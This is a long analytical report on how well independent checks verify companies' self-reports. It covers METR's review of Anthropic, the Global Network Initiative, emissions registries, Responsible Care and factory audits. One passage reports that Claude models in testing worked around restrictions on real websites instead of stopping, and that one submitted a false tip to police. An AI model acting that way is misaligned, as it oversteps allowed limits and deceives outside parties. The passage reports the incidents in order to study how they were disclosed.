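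On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR's work may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors in such filings. As with the labelling of AI images, the voluntary check and the law both encouraged the same action at about the same time.

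### What METR could not publish

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take a great deal on trust. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is better than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if faster AI development is dangerous, publishing a guide to it would be too. But Anthropic could use this reason to redact almost anything that matters, since the most informative evidence about why its research has sped up will nearly always help a rival do the same. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

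METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Unlike readers of OpenAI's case study, readers of METR's assessment know roughly where the gaps are, which removes much of the harm of selective disclosure.

Readers can see where the redactions are but can't judge the evidence behind them. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about them. Other experts might therefore have read it differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, inferred that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He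 may be right, but the public has to rely on METR's account. He supported a proposal that Congress use its legal powers to see the full evidence.

METR's assessment is more credible than Anthropic's because METR didn't write the August report and took no money for checking it. METR's criticism is also more credible than its praise, since an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for future access has some reason to be gentle. METR nevertheless published a finding that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid.

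### When a company reports its own failure

Companies disclose some failures themselves. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous uses of its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security specialist's commentary, Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and raised its assessment of one chemical and biological risk as a result. The admission is credible, but it casts doubt on the company's earlier assurances, because Anthropic had judged that risk in good faith while one of its safeguards wasn't working as it believed.

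On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a longer account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

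The basic facts are very likely true, because Anthropic admitted something it could probably have hidden. The police had marked the tip as spam and might never have traced it to the company. The suspension of testing on the live internet also counts in Anthropic's favour, because it makes it harder to learn how a model behaves on real websites, but outsiders can't easily confirm that the company carried it out.

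Anthropic's view that the impact was minimal deserves less weight because it depends on how thoroughly the company searched for other incidents and on who decides what counts as harm. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

That delay could reflect either weak monitoring or a lack of candour. Anthropic may have taken nearly two months to notice the tip, in which case it may still have been candid once it knew. Or it may have noticed within days and waited to tell the police, in which case its monitoring worked. To tell these apart, an outsider needs to know when staff first noticed the problem as well as when they reported it. A framework could easily call for both dates whenever a company describes an incident.

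The false tip also shows a limit of every check of a company's reports. Anthropic published its risk report for February to July in mid-August. If nobody at the company had noticed the tip by then, even an honest report would have left it out, and a reviewer working from the report would have had no reason to look for it. Only someone searching the records of Claude's actions could have found it.

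### What each depth of check can detect

The table compares the three kinds of check on problems like those that outsiders found in AI developers' reports.

| Problem | Reading the report | Scoring the public record | Inspecting internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company gives a link or a slogan instead of an answer | Yes | Yes, and a better answer elsewhere may turn up | Yes |
| A company presents a plan as existing practice | Only if the wording gives it away | Only if another document contradicts it | Yes, if the reviewer sees the right records |
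| A company has a safeguard but doesn't mention it | No | No, it scores zero | Yes |
| A company miscounts its own survey | No | No | Yes, with the individual answers |
| A company is more confident in public than in private | No | No | Yes, with the private version |
| A company hasn't noticed an incident | No | No | Only by searching the underlying records |
| A company would have acted the same way without the framework | Rarely | Rarely, if dates show that the practice came first | Sometimes, from documents written at the time |

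The last column looks best, but inspection takes far more work. METR used about 27 weeks of one person's work to examine one question at one company. Wang and colleagues produced 480 scores. If each score had taken as much work as METR's inspection, one person would have needed about 250 years. Many would take much less, since confirming that a company has a programme against insider threats shouldn't take months. Even so, inspectors will only ever be able to inspect a small part of what companies report, so it matters a great deal who chooses that part.

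Anthropic agreed to METR's inspection but could have refused it, as any other developer still can. This makes comparisons between companies unfair. The public knows that Anthropic's private estimate was less reassuring than its public statement because Anthropic let METR read both. A rival that let nobody in may have a wider gap between the two, and no outsider would know. The auditors that signatories of the 2026 White House accord have agreed to hire could reduce this problem, but only if the companies give them similar access.

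## What did independent assessment reveal in the Global Network Initiative?

Anthropic could have refused METR's review, but a company that joins the Global Network Initiative (GNI) must accept an outside assessment every two or three years. GNI, whose members include companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, was founded in 2008 to address government demands that technology companies censor content or hand over user data. Google, Microsoft and Meta are members. Member companies promise to follow GNI's principles on free expression and privacy, for instance by asking a government for the legal basis of its demand and interpreting the demand narrowly.

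The founders were responding to a scandal over internet companies' conduct in China. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2013), a digital rights group, recalled that trust between internet companies and human rights groups had reached a low point in 2006. Yahoo had given the Chinese government data about a journalist, Shi Tao, whom China then arrested and convicted, and Google was censoring its Chinese search engine.

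GNI is the nearest precedent for Partnership on AI's programme because its assessments also rest on case studies, and the company can write the first draft of these itself. But GNI has three checks that Partnership on AI left out: an assessor must verify what the company writes, outsiders suggest which cases to examine, and some of the company's likely critics read the result.

### How an assessment works

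GNI has changed its assessment procedure several times. Its *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024) gives the current instructions, written for the fifth round of assessments. A new member assesses itself after a year. For the later independent assessments, GNI accredits and trains a pool of assessors, which has included law firms, accountants and consultancies. The company chooses an assessor from the pool, negotiates the fee and pays it, as is also common in factory auditing.

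GNI has rules to limit assessors' conflicts of interest. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ*, assessors must follow a gifts policy, and for 12 months after an assessment they can't take a job with the company or do other GNI-related work for it. But the next assessment is two or three years away, so the ban expires before the company chooses its next assessor, and a firm that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

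The assessor begins with a process review, a long questionnaire about the company's systems. This review mostly tests policy claims. The questions cover, for example, who on the board oversees the principles and what staff do when a government won't put its demand in writing. Some answers have a suggested length of 50 words, and the question about whether the company has procedures for challenging demands in court is yes/no.

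The case studies, usually eight, are supposed to show what the company did in practice. GNI suggests that four should concern specific government demands, two about free expression and two about privacy, and it strongly encourages two more on how the company looked for risks in advance, such as before entering a new country. The company and GNI's civil society, investor and academic members all propose cases. The assessor draws up a list from these proposals and must agree on it with the company. The company can therefore block a case, but the assessor must list every rejected suggestion in the report and explain why it was left out.

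The template for each case has five boxes: a short summary, the relevant company policies, what the company did and whether it used those policies, why the case is in the assessment, and the assessor's comments. The company may draft the first four, but the assessor must then verify them. Only the assessor writes the fifth, which has no equivalent in Partnership on AI's template. Each case should draw on original documents and interviews with people who handled it.

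The company sees the draft report twice and can correct errors or remove confidential information. The assessor must state whether it had enough access to do the assessment. GNI members who review the report then have three weeks to read it on a secure website, where they can't download or print it. They then question the assessor and the company at a meeting, spending at least an hour on each company. The assessor may not tell them anything confidential that the company kept out of the report.

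Until 2024, GNI's board alone reviewed assessments. Now a group drawn from the wider membership makes an initial finding, and the board makes the final one. The initial finding needs support from two-thirds of the group and at least half of each constituency, including the companies. Civil society groups can therefore block a favourable finding if most of them object. The company under assessment doesn't vote, but the other companies can apparently block an unfavourable finding in the same way.

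The reviewers decide whether the company is making a "good faith effort" to apply GNI's principles and improving over time, not whether it handled any particular case correctly. The public gets GNI's summary, from which the company can exclude any non-public information, and a statement from the company in whatever format it likes. The full report stays confidential unless the board agrees to release it. GNI advises companies to avoid the words "compliance" and "pass" when they announce the result. This is sensible, since a company can make a good-faith effort and still give a government data it should have withheld. But GNI used the word "compliant" in its own announcements in 2014 and 2016.

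### Thirty assessments and no failures

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) published its first assessments, of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, in January 2014. Its *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) acknowledged that the companies had limited the assessors' access to information by invoking attorney-client privilege, which protects a client's confidential communications with its lawyers. A company that receives a doubtful demand will usually ask its lawyers what to do, so the privileged documents are often the ones that would explain its decision.

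The companies also influenced what the assessors examined. The assessments concentrated on the products that each company thought posed the greatest risks, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Report Finds Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo Compliant with Free Expression* (2014). *Global Networking Initiative assesses Google, Microsoft, and Yahoo on compliance with privacy* (2014), a post on the Canadian privacy lawyer's blog privacylawyer.ca, noted with concern that Microsoft's assessment had left out Skype China. GNI said it had consulted its non-company members about the choice of cases, but Access Now, another digital rights group, objected in *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments* that the companies had proposed the cases from a set that only they knew. The group also complained that GNI hadn't published the recommendations company by company, which made it hard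 for outsiders to check whether anyone had followed them.

The next rounds were larger. The second covered five companies and 59 cases (Global Network Initiative, 2016). The third covered 11 companies, including several telephone operators that had joined in 2017. The fourth also covered 11, and the Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023) describes it in the most detail. The assessors conducted 114 interviews and examined 88 cases, about ten interviews and eight cases per company. Only 39 of the cases involved a specific government demand, while a single company may receive thousands in the same period.

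GNI had dealt with some of Access Now's complaints by then. Of the 88 cases, 68 were in response to suggestions from civil society groups, investors or academics, and GNI published examples of the recommendations for most of the companies. All the assessors in the fourth round said they had enough access. When a company wouldn't hand over a document, they had got the information in other ways, such as reading it on an employee's screen or comparing a government's demand with the company's reply.

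Letting outsiders choose the cases can make it much easier to tell good companies from bad ones. Suppose one company handles 90% of its difficult demands well and another handles 40% well. If outsiders picked eight demands at random from each, the better company would have handled at least six of them well about 96% of the time, and the worse company only about 5% of the time. A single case picked by each company would barely distinguish them. GNI's outsiders don't pick at random, though. They can usually suggest only cases they have heard about, and they may never hear about a demand that a company quietly agreed to. GNI also doesn't publish how many cases a company handled well, so only people who read the confidential reports could make this comparison.

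GNI has never announced a negative finding. Over four rounds, it completed 30 assessments, counting a company once for each round in which it was assessed, and did not find that any company had fallen short of a good-faith effort. GNI can penalize a company by requiring it to correct a problem, placing it under special review for 120 days or longer, or ending its membership. None of the announcements of results in 2014, 2016 and 2023 mentions any of these steps.

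The companies may have deserved all 30 findings. Those willing to join GNI were probably more committed than most, and a company that knows an assessor is coming has time to fix its worst problems. The standard is also lenient, because a company with serious weaknesses can meet it by trying to improve. BT and Ericsson were both found to be improving over time in their first assessments. Companies also held 10 of the 22 board seats in the fourth round, so they helped judge one another.

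A company that expects a bad result could also leave. GNI's lists show that Millicom and Telefónica took part in the third round but not the fourth, and that BT and Vodafone took part in the fourth but aren't on the list for the fifth. Nothing suggests that they were avoiding a bad finding, and a company can leave a voluntary body for many reasons. But GNI's record covers only the companies that stayed long enough to be assessed.

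Outsiders have never seen a company fail an assessment, so a favourable finding from the board is weak evidence for them. The conduct of GNI's other members may be better evidence. Human rights groups on the board read reports that the public can't, and they could resign if they thought the findings were a sham. Many have stayed, but this isn't conclusive either, because they have other reasons to stay, including access to the companies.

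The results of the fifth round have been slow to appear. GNI started the round in July 2024 and is assessing companies in three groups. According to the *GNI Annual Report 2024*, the round includes 14 companies, three of which were assessed that year. Aung (2025), in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*, wrote that GNI would decide on those three in the first half of 2025 and publish the outcomes in its annual reports for 2025 and 2026. In July 2026, the newest report listed in GNI's *Annual reports* was still the one for 2024. GNI was also slow to report on the fourth round, publishing its report two years after the end of the period it covered.

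### The surveillance that assessors couldn't see

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was conducting mass surveillance, partly through data held by internet companies. GNI's assessors were examining Google, Microsoft and Yahoo at about that time. The disclosures were an accidental test of the assessment method because they concerned the same companies and the same subject, government access to users' data.

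The assessors could say almost nothing about how companies handled secret national security demands, because US law barred the companies from disclosing certain demands, even to an assessor bound by confidentiality. The board would therefore have reached the same finding whether a company had fought every secret order or eagerly complied with all of them, so the finding is not evidence of either.

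EFF resigned from GNI on 10 October 2013, three months before the first results came out. It had been a member since the beginning and had helped negotiate the principles. In its letter, EFF wrote that it no longer believed that audits, "no matter how independent", would uncover the weaknesses governments had secretly created in the companies' products. EFF objected that the companies weren't free to tell the truth, though it didn't accuse them of lying, and it could no longer put its name to joint statements that depended on what they said.

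EFF was right about the secret orders. The same law would have constrained an assessor who was better paid, more sceptical, or chosen by GNI instead of the company. But EFF's argument applies less to the rest of an assessment. If a government openly asks a company to remove a news story, the company can usually show the assessor both the demand and its reply, and the assessor can learn a good deal from them.

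When GNI announced the results in January 2014, it said that its assessors had been unable to assess how the companies responded to US national security demands, and it used this to argue for changing the law. Readers therefore knew what the assessment didn't cover, as they did with the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic. GNI's assessors were worse off in one respect, because they had never seen the missing evidence, while METR had seen the material it couldn't publish.

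Human Rights Watch (2014), which had a seat on GNI's board, thought future assessments could partly overcome the secrecy. An assessor who can't see how a company answers secret orders can still check whether it has challenged excessive secrecy in court, protected its users' data by technical means and lobbied to change surveillance law. These steps are easier to verify, and a company happy to cooperate with mass surveillance would be less likely to take them.

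By that measure the three companies did fairly well. Hickok, who summarised the 2014 report for a GNI member in Bangalore and later became GNI's managing director, noted that they had asked the US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance for permission to publish figures on the orders they received. They had also supported legislation to allow this. But both steps came after Snowden had embarrassed them in front of their customers, so they may be better evidence of how the companies responded to bad publicity than of how they behaved before it.

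### Why GNI keeps the cases confidential

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) defends its secrecy mainly by arguing that publishing the cases could hurt the users it wants to protect. *Assessment Reports*, the page that introduces its public summaries, explains that GNI aggregates cases and anonymises some so that companies can keep pushing back against excessive demands.

An example from the first round shows why withholding names might matter. A government asked a company to block search results for a news story within its country. The company asked for the legal basis of the request, the government never replied, and the company did not block the results. If GNI had named the country and the company, officials there would have learned that citing a law might have worked better. They might also have retaliated against the company's local employees.

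Confidentiality also makes companies more willing to discuss awkward cases with human rights groups. A company that expected its mistakes to be made public would choose safer cases or refuse more of the outsiders' suggestions. This is a strong argument for keeping some details secret, but a weaker one for withholding information from the board, which companies may do to protect trade secrets. GNI created part of that problem by putting companies' competitors on the board that reads the reports.

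GNI has gradually published more. In 2016 it described some cases without hiding the names, and in February 2024 it released a selection from the fourth round. In *GNI Releases Case Studies from the Fourth Assessment Cycle* (2024), it warned that these weren't necessarily representative, because it had left out many of the most sensitive cases and edited the rest. So the published cases were selected twice, first for the assessment and then for the public. Outsiders reading them are in much the same position as readers of Partnership on AI's collection, with the important difference that an assessor has checked the facts in GNI's cases.

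GNI also replies that it can't determine whether companies acted properly every time, because they serve billions of people and receive thousands of demands a year. That is true, but it doesn't explain the small sample. An assessor could check a few hundred randomly chosen demands, at least for basic points such as whether the government put the demand in writing, and estimate how often the company followed its own rules. GNI states that its cases are not meant to be statistically representative, and that readers can't use them to draw conclusions about all the demands a company receives.

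### What changed at the companies

The assessments found changes, and some of the evidence is better than anything in the AI case studies. Vodafone is the clearest example. It received recommendations after its first assessment, in 2019, and in the next round the assessor reported that the company had increased its training on free expression and privacy, added standard human rights questions to its procedures and introduced controls to monitor whether staff followed its policy on police and government demands.

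This claimed change can be traced to a cause, because the recommendation came first, the company acted afterwards, and someone outside the company checked that it had. When Adobe and the BBC credited Partnership on AI's framework with a decision, the dates were evidence against their claims. Vodafone might have made the changes without the recommendation. Companies see their assessor's draft and talk to the assessor for months, so a recommendation can easily describe something the staff already wanted to do. Even then, the recommendation may have helped them get funding for it.

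Other recommendations were much less demanding. BT's assessor suggested that the company mention GNI more often when dealing with governments, partly to "raise the profile of the GNI". Yahoo's assessor emphasised continuity while the company changed owners. None of the recommendations are binding, so a company may reject them. *Starting from the top*, Access Now's comment on the third round, noted that GNI had made more recommendations about governance than about anything else. Governance matters, but a company can improve it without refusing any more government demands.

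The same is true of many of the improvements that assessors confirmed. Between 2019 and 2021 Google created a council of senior executives that meets every quarter to review threats to human rights. An assessor can confirm that this council exists and read what it discussed. To know whether it protects users, we would need to see decisions that Google would have made differently without it.

The refused demands come closer to showing an effect on users. Because the company refused the request to remove the news story, people in that country could still find it through the company's search engine. The Global Network Initiative reported in 2016 that companies using its approach had denied other requests in full or in part. Human Rights Watch described the companies' methods of resisting censorship as "far more systematic and aggressive" than before. It had seen more of the evidence than the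 public had, but as a board member it was also praising a process it helped to run.

It isn't clear how much of this resistance GNI caused. A company outside GNI might have asked the same government the same question. GNI hasn't compared its members' refusals with those of similar companies that never joined, or published the share of demands its members refused before and after joining.

EFF's resignation letter contains some of the more persuasive testimony in GNI's favour. In it, EFF credited the greater awareness of censorship and surveillance at internet companies "in great part to initiatives like the GNI", and noted that many of the large companies now published figures on government demands. A group justifying its departure had little reason to exaggerate GNI's achievements, though EFF had some reason to think well of a body it had spent years helping to build.

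The companies also faced other pressures. Snowden's disclosures made it harder for them to stay silent about government demands, although Google had published figures since 2010 and Microsoft had started a few months before the disclosures. By the fourth round, some members were also subject to new laws. France, for example, already required Orange to look for human rights risks in its operations and try to prevent them. GNI described Orange's assessment as its first chance to examine how its principles could prepare a company for such a law, and how the law could support the principles. A company may need only one set of procedures for both, so even an assessor with full access could struggle to tell whether the law or the principles had caused it to act.

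## Did factory audits and environmental programmes find real change behind company reports?

The Global Network Initiative has never compared its members with similar companies that did not join, but researchers have made this comparison for two American environmental programmes. They could do so because companies had to report their fuel use or toxic emissions to the government whether or not they joined. The researchers did not find that joining either programme had made companies cleaner, although both programmes collected members' own reports of progress. Audits of clothing factories provide evidence about what inspectors write down and what they miss. The most useful evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed who chose and paid the auditors of industrial plants, and then measured the pollution.

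### Power companies that reported cuts while their emissions rose

Under a 1992 law, the US Department of Energy ran a registry where companies could voluntarily report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared what electric utilities reported with what they emitted. As a group, the participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, even though the emissions of utilities that didn't participate fell.

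The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), which describes an earlier version of the study, explains how the researchers checked the companies' reports. Utilities also had to give a federal energy regulator detailed data on their fuel use, from which the researchers could estimate their carbon dioxide emissions. Of the 550 registry reports in the study, 323 came from companies whose emissions had increased.

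The registry's rules gave the companies so much freedom that they didn't need to lie. A company could report on the whole business or only on individual projects. It could measure reductions against its emissions in any year from 1987 to 1990, the average of those years, or an estimate of what it would otherwise have emitted.

Suppose a utility's emissions rose from 10 million tonnes in 1990 to 11 million some years later because its customers used more electricity. In that time it also refitted one power station, which saved 200,000 tonnes a year. The utility could report the refit alone and claim a reduction of 200,000 tonnes. Or it could estimate that it would have emitted 11.5 million tonnes without any of its efficiency measures, and claim a reduction of 500,000. Both claims could be true, and a reader of either would probably think the utility's emissions had fallen.

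Lyon said the companies were "taking advantage of lax and inconsistent reporting rules" rather than lying. This is selective disclosure, and the fuel data show how misleading it was. Partnership on AI's template gives companies similar freedom, because they choose the case and don't have to describe what they did before joining.

Participants tended to be large companies facing growing demand, while those that stayed out were smaller and growing slowly, so the participants' rising emissions don't prove that they were careless. A growing utility can burn more fuel in total even as it produces each unit of electricity more cleanly. Kim and Lyon therefore also looked at changes in carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of output, and found that participating in the registry had no significant effect in either direction.

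Compulsory reporting has a better record in the same industry. Since 2010, facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which publishes the figures. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, compared power plants that had to report with plants that didn't, before and after the rule began. They found that plants that had to report cut their emission rates by 7%, with a stronger effect at plants owned by publicly traded companies. They also detected some strategic behaviour in the compulsory reporting.

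The two studies cover different years and use different methods, so we can't attribute the whole difference to compulsion. But the compulsory programme removed the two choices that had made the voluntary reports misleading. A facility couldn't report only its best project, and it had to report its emissions rather than what it had saved.

A voluntary registry can also remove some of these choices. In 2006 the Department of Energy began requiring participants to report reductions across the whole company. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI comments on repealing DOE's 1605(b) Regulations*, the department has since proposed to rescind its rules on reporting, certification and independent verification.

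### The chemical industry's promise

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, resembles Partnership on AI's framework more closely. According to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, partly because of an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. The industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

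The programme contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for pollution. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide how much to reduce and how. King and Lenox pointed out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Every year, each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report, and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

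To find out what the programme achieved, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories have had to report their emissions of listed chemicals since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, with data up to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit and measured how far each one was above or below that level.

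Companies that joined Responsible Care polluted more, on average, than comparable companies that didn't. This may be because companies with poor records had the most to gain from a programme that improved the industry's reputation. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

However, the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That method relies mainly on companies that joined or left during the study, and there weren't many of them, as membership only grew from 130 companies to 160. The data therefore provide no evidence that Responsible Care helped its members reduce pollution, but they are too weak to show that it did harm. King and Lenox drew much the same conclusion.

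Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could therefore have published an accurate case study of the pollution it had prevented since joining, even though similar companies outside the programme were doing at least as well.

Responsible Care has several possible defences. Its members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme also covered emergency planning, transport and worker safety, which King and Lenox did not measure. The industry began to improve faster after 1989, and nearly all of that acceleration came from non-members, so the programme may also have influenced companies that never joined. King and Lenox suggested that it might have drawn outsiders' attention to those companies.

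In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for existing differences between companies that joined Responsible Care and those that didn't. They used the fact that a company joins as a whole, for reasons that may have little to do with any one plant. Suppose local politicians force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also comes under the programme, though the pressure in New Jersey wouldn't directly make that plant cleaner. If Responsible Care works, plants like the one in Louisiana should improve more than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join.

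Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee, using the number of employees as a rough measure of output. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants did worse than the others. A draft of the study put the difference at 7–9% for air pollution weighted by toxicity. The average plant was improving by about 6% a year, so membership would have put a plant roughly a year behind. The method assumes that a cleaner process developed at one plant doesn't spread to the company's other plants. That may not be quite right, but spreading would make members look better rather than worse.

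### Certification that made no measurable difference

The chemical industry went beyond unverified reports when its association made certification by an outside body compulsory from 2005. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reported in 2006 that members' performance had levelled off in some areas and that a lack of outside support for the programme had led to calls for independent oversight.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compares members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and reports that certification had no discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Serious accidents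 are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

This suggests that auditors may not be enough to make a voluntary framework work. One likely reason for the result is that Responsible Care set standards for management rather than for pollution. A certifier can confirm that a company has a waste reduction programme, with a manager in charge and regular meetings, without finding out whether the company produces less waste. In the terms used for AI case studies, the certifier would be verifying a policy claim and perhaps a practice claim, while the researchers were looking for an effect.

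The law also came to require most of what Responsible Care asked of companies. According to Quality Digest, 87% of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. Certifying that a company does what the law already requires is unlikely to change much.

King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care with an American nuclear power industry programme that an earlier study had judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear programme had fewer members, who competed less with one another, and it had the backing of a government regulator. The industry's own inspectors had twice passed their assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". A single successful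 programme can't establish this, especially one with other advantages.

### What factory auditors write down

Clothing and shoe brands began checking their suppliers long before AI companies had anything comparable. A brand typically writes a code of conduct on things like pay, working hours and safety, and auditors visit the factories to check compliance. These visits are often called social audits.

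In *Does monitoring improve labor standards?*, Locke, Qin and Brause (2007) used audits of more than 800 of Nike's suppliers in 51 countries, conducted between 1998 and 2005, to examine whether checking factories against a code improved conditions. The results were discouraging, and Distelhorst and Locke later cited the study in *Does Compliance Pay?* among several that found major violations persisting at factories under private monitoring. The audits clearly hadn't solved the problem, though conditions might have been even worse without them.

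Nike had better results when it changed how factories worked. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) examines its efforts to get suppliers in 11 developing countries to adopt lean manufacturing, a way of organising production to reduce waste and delays. Across more than 300 factories, adoption was associated with a fall of 15 percentage points in violations of labour standards, mainly on wages and working hours, but had no effect on health and safety.

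This pattern makes sense if some violations result from bad planning. A factory that falls behind on an order will often make its workers stay late, so better scheduling could reduce overtime even if managers care no more about the code than before. But better scheduling doesn't fix violations such as locked fire exits. The improvement was real but covered only part of the code, so a company that reported it as progress on "labour standards" would make it sound broader than it was.

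Audits also measure conditions imperfectly, because the number of violations reported depends partly on who conducts the audit and who pays for it. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, when their team was all male or had visited the supplier before, and when the supplier rather than the buyer paid.

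Some of these differences could reflect the factories themselves. A supplier that pays for its own audit may be better run, and one that auditors have visited before may have fixed the problems they found. But when badly trained auditors report fewer problems, it is much more likely that they missed some than that the factories were safer.

A falling number of violations can therefore be misleading. Suppose a factory has the same 20 violations two years in a row. A well-trained team finds 15 of them in the first year, and a less experienced team finds nine in the second. The brand could truthfully report that recorded violations had fallen by 40%. To interpret that figure, readers would need to know who carried out each audit and who paid for it.

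Sometimes auditors find a problem and leave it out of their report. In a report on social audits, Human Rights Watch described suppliers that appointed and paid their own auditing firms. Auditors described being asked to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails. The buyer or supplier may then know about a danger that doesn't appear in the audit report, and anyone who relies on that report, including the brand's customers, will think the factory is safer than it is.

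### A certificate three weeks before the fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the factory had been certified under SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, a federal report found that the factory had no fire alarms, that both exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and that an illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs. The factory owners' supporters blamed sabotage, but locked exits and barred windows stopped people from getting out, however the fire started.

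Social Accountability International, a non-profit in New York, owned the standard. Its affiliate licensed certifying companies, including the Italian firm RINA. RINA issued the certificate without visiting the factory, because it had passed the inspection to a Pakistani firm, RI&CA, whose inspectors visited in June and July.

Pakistan Today's *Safety Last* reports that Pakistan's commerce ministry offered factories up to 400,000 rupees, about $4,100, towards the cost of an SA8000 inspection, but paid the full amount only if the factory got its certificate. RI&CA's inspections had led to 118 certificates in about five years, while a larger competitor had awarded 46 in twice the time. RI&CA may have inspected more factories, so these counts don't prove that it was lenient, but Pakistan Today also reported that its approval rate was unusually high.

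RINA (2018) maintained that the factory met the standard when it was audited and that conditions had changed in the two months before the fire. But Abdulrauf Shaikh, who inspected the factory for a European clothing company in 2010, 2011 and July 2012, found a locked fire exit every time, which is hard to reconcile with RINA's account. RINA has not released the audit report, citing legal reasons, so outsiders can't check what its subcontractor recorded.

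RINA's inspectors may nevertheless have seen a factory that looked safe. One former worker told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers installed fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. Other survivors said managers had threatened to fire them if they didn't lie to auditors about working conditions. When an audit takes place on an agreed date, the auditor can accurately report conditions that exist only on that day.

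The certificate also helped the owners resist other checks. Shaikh recalled that when he confronted them about the problems, they told him they were already certified and said, "Whether you pass us or fail us, that's your issue." After the fire, their lawyer cited the certificate as evidence that they had run a model business. An inaccurate certificate can be worse than none, because a company can use it to answer people who have noticed something wrong.

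RINA later stopped issuing SA8000 certificates in Pakistan, and Social Accountability International banned subcontracted audits there. RINA also says that the standard's fire safety requirements became much stricter. These changes came only after the disaster, although Shaikh had been finding the same locked exit for two years.

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. Brands and trade unions responded with the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement under which independent engineers inspected factories. Brands that signed could face legal action for breaking their promises, so the Accord wasn't voluntary in the same sense as the AI frameworks. The engineers also published their findings, whereas the Ali Enterprises audit is still secret.

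### Changing who pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the Gujarat trial, which examined whether better incentives could make auditors more honest. Since 1996, a court order had required the state's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the plant's air and water pollution. The trial, run with the state's pollution regulator, tested a different arrangement.

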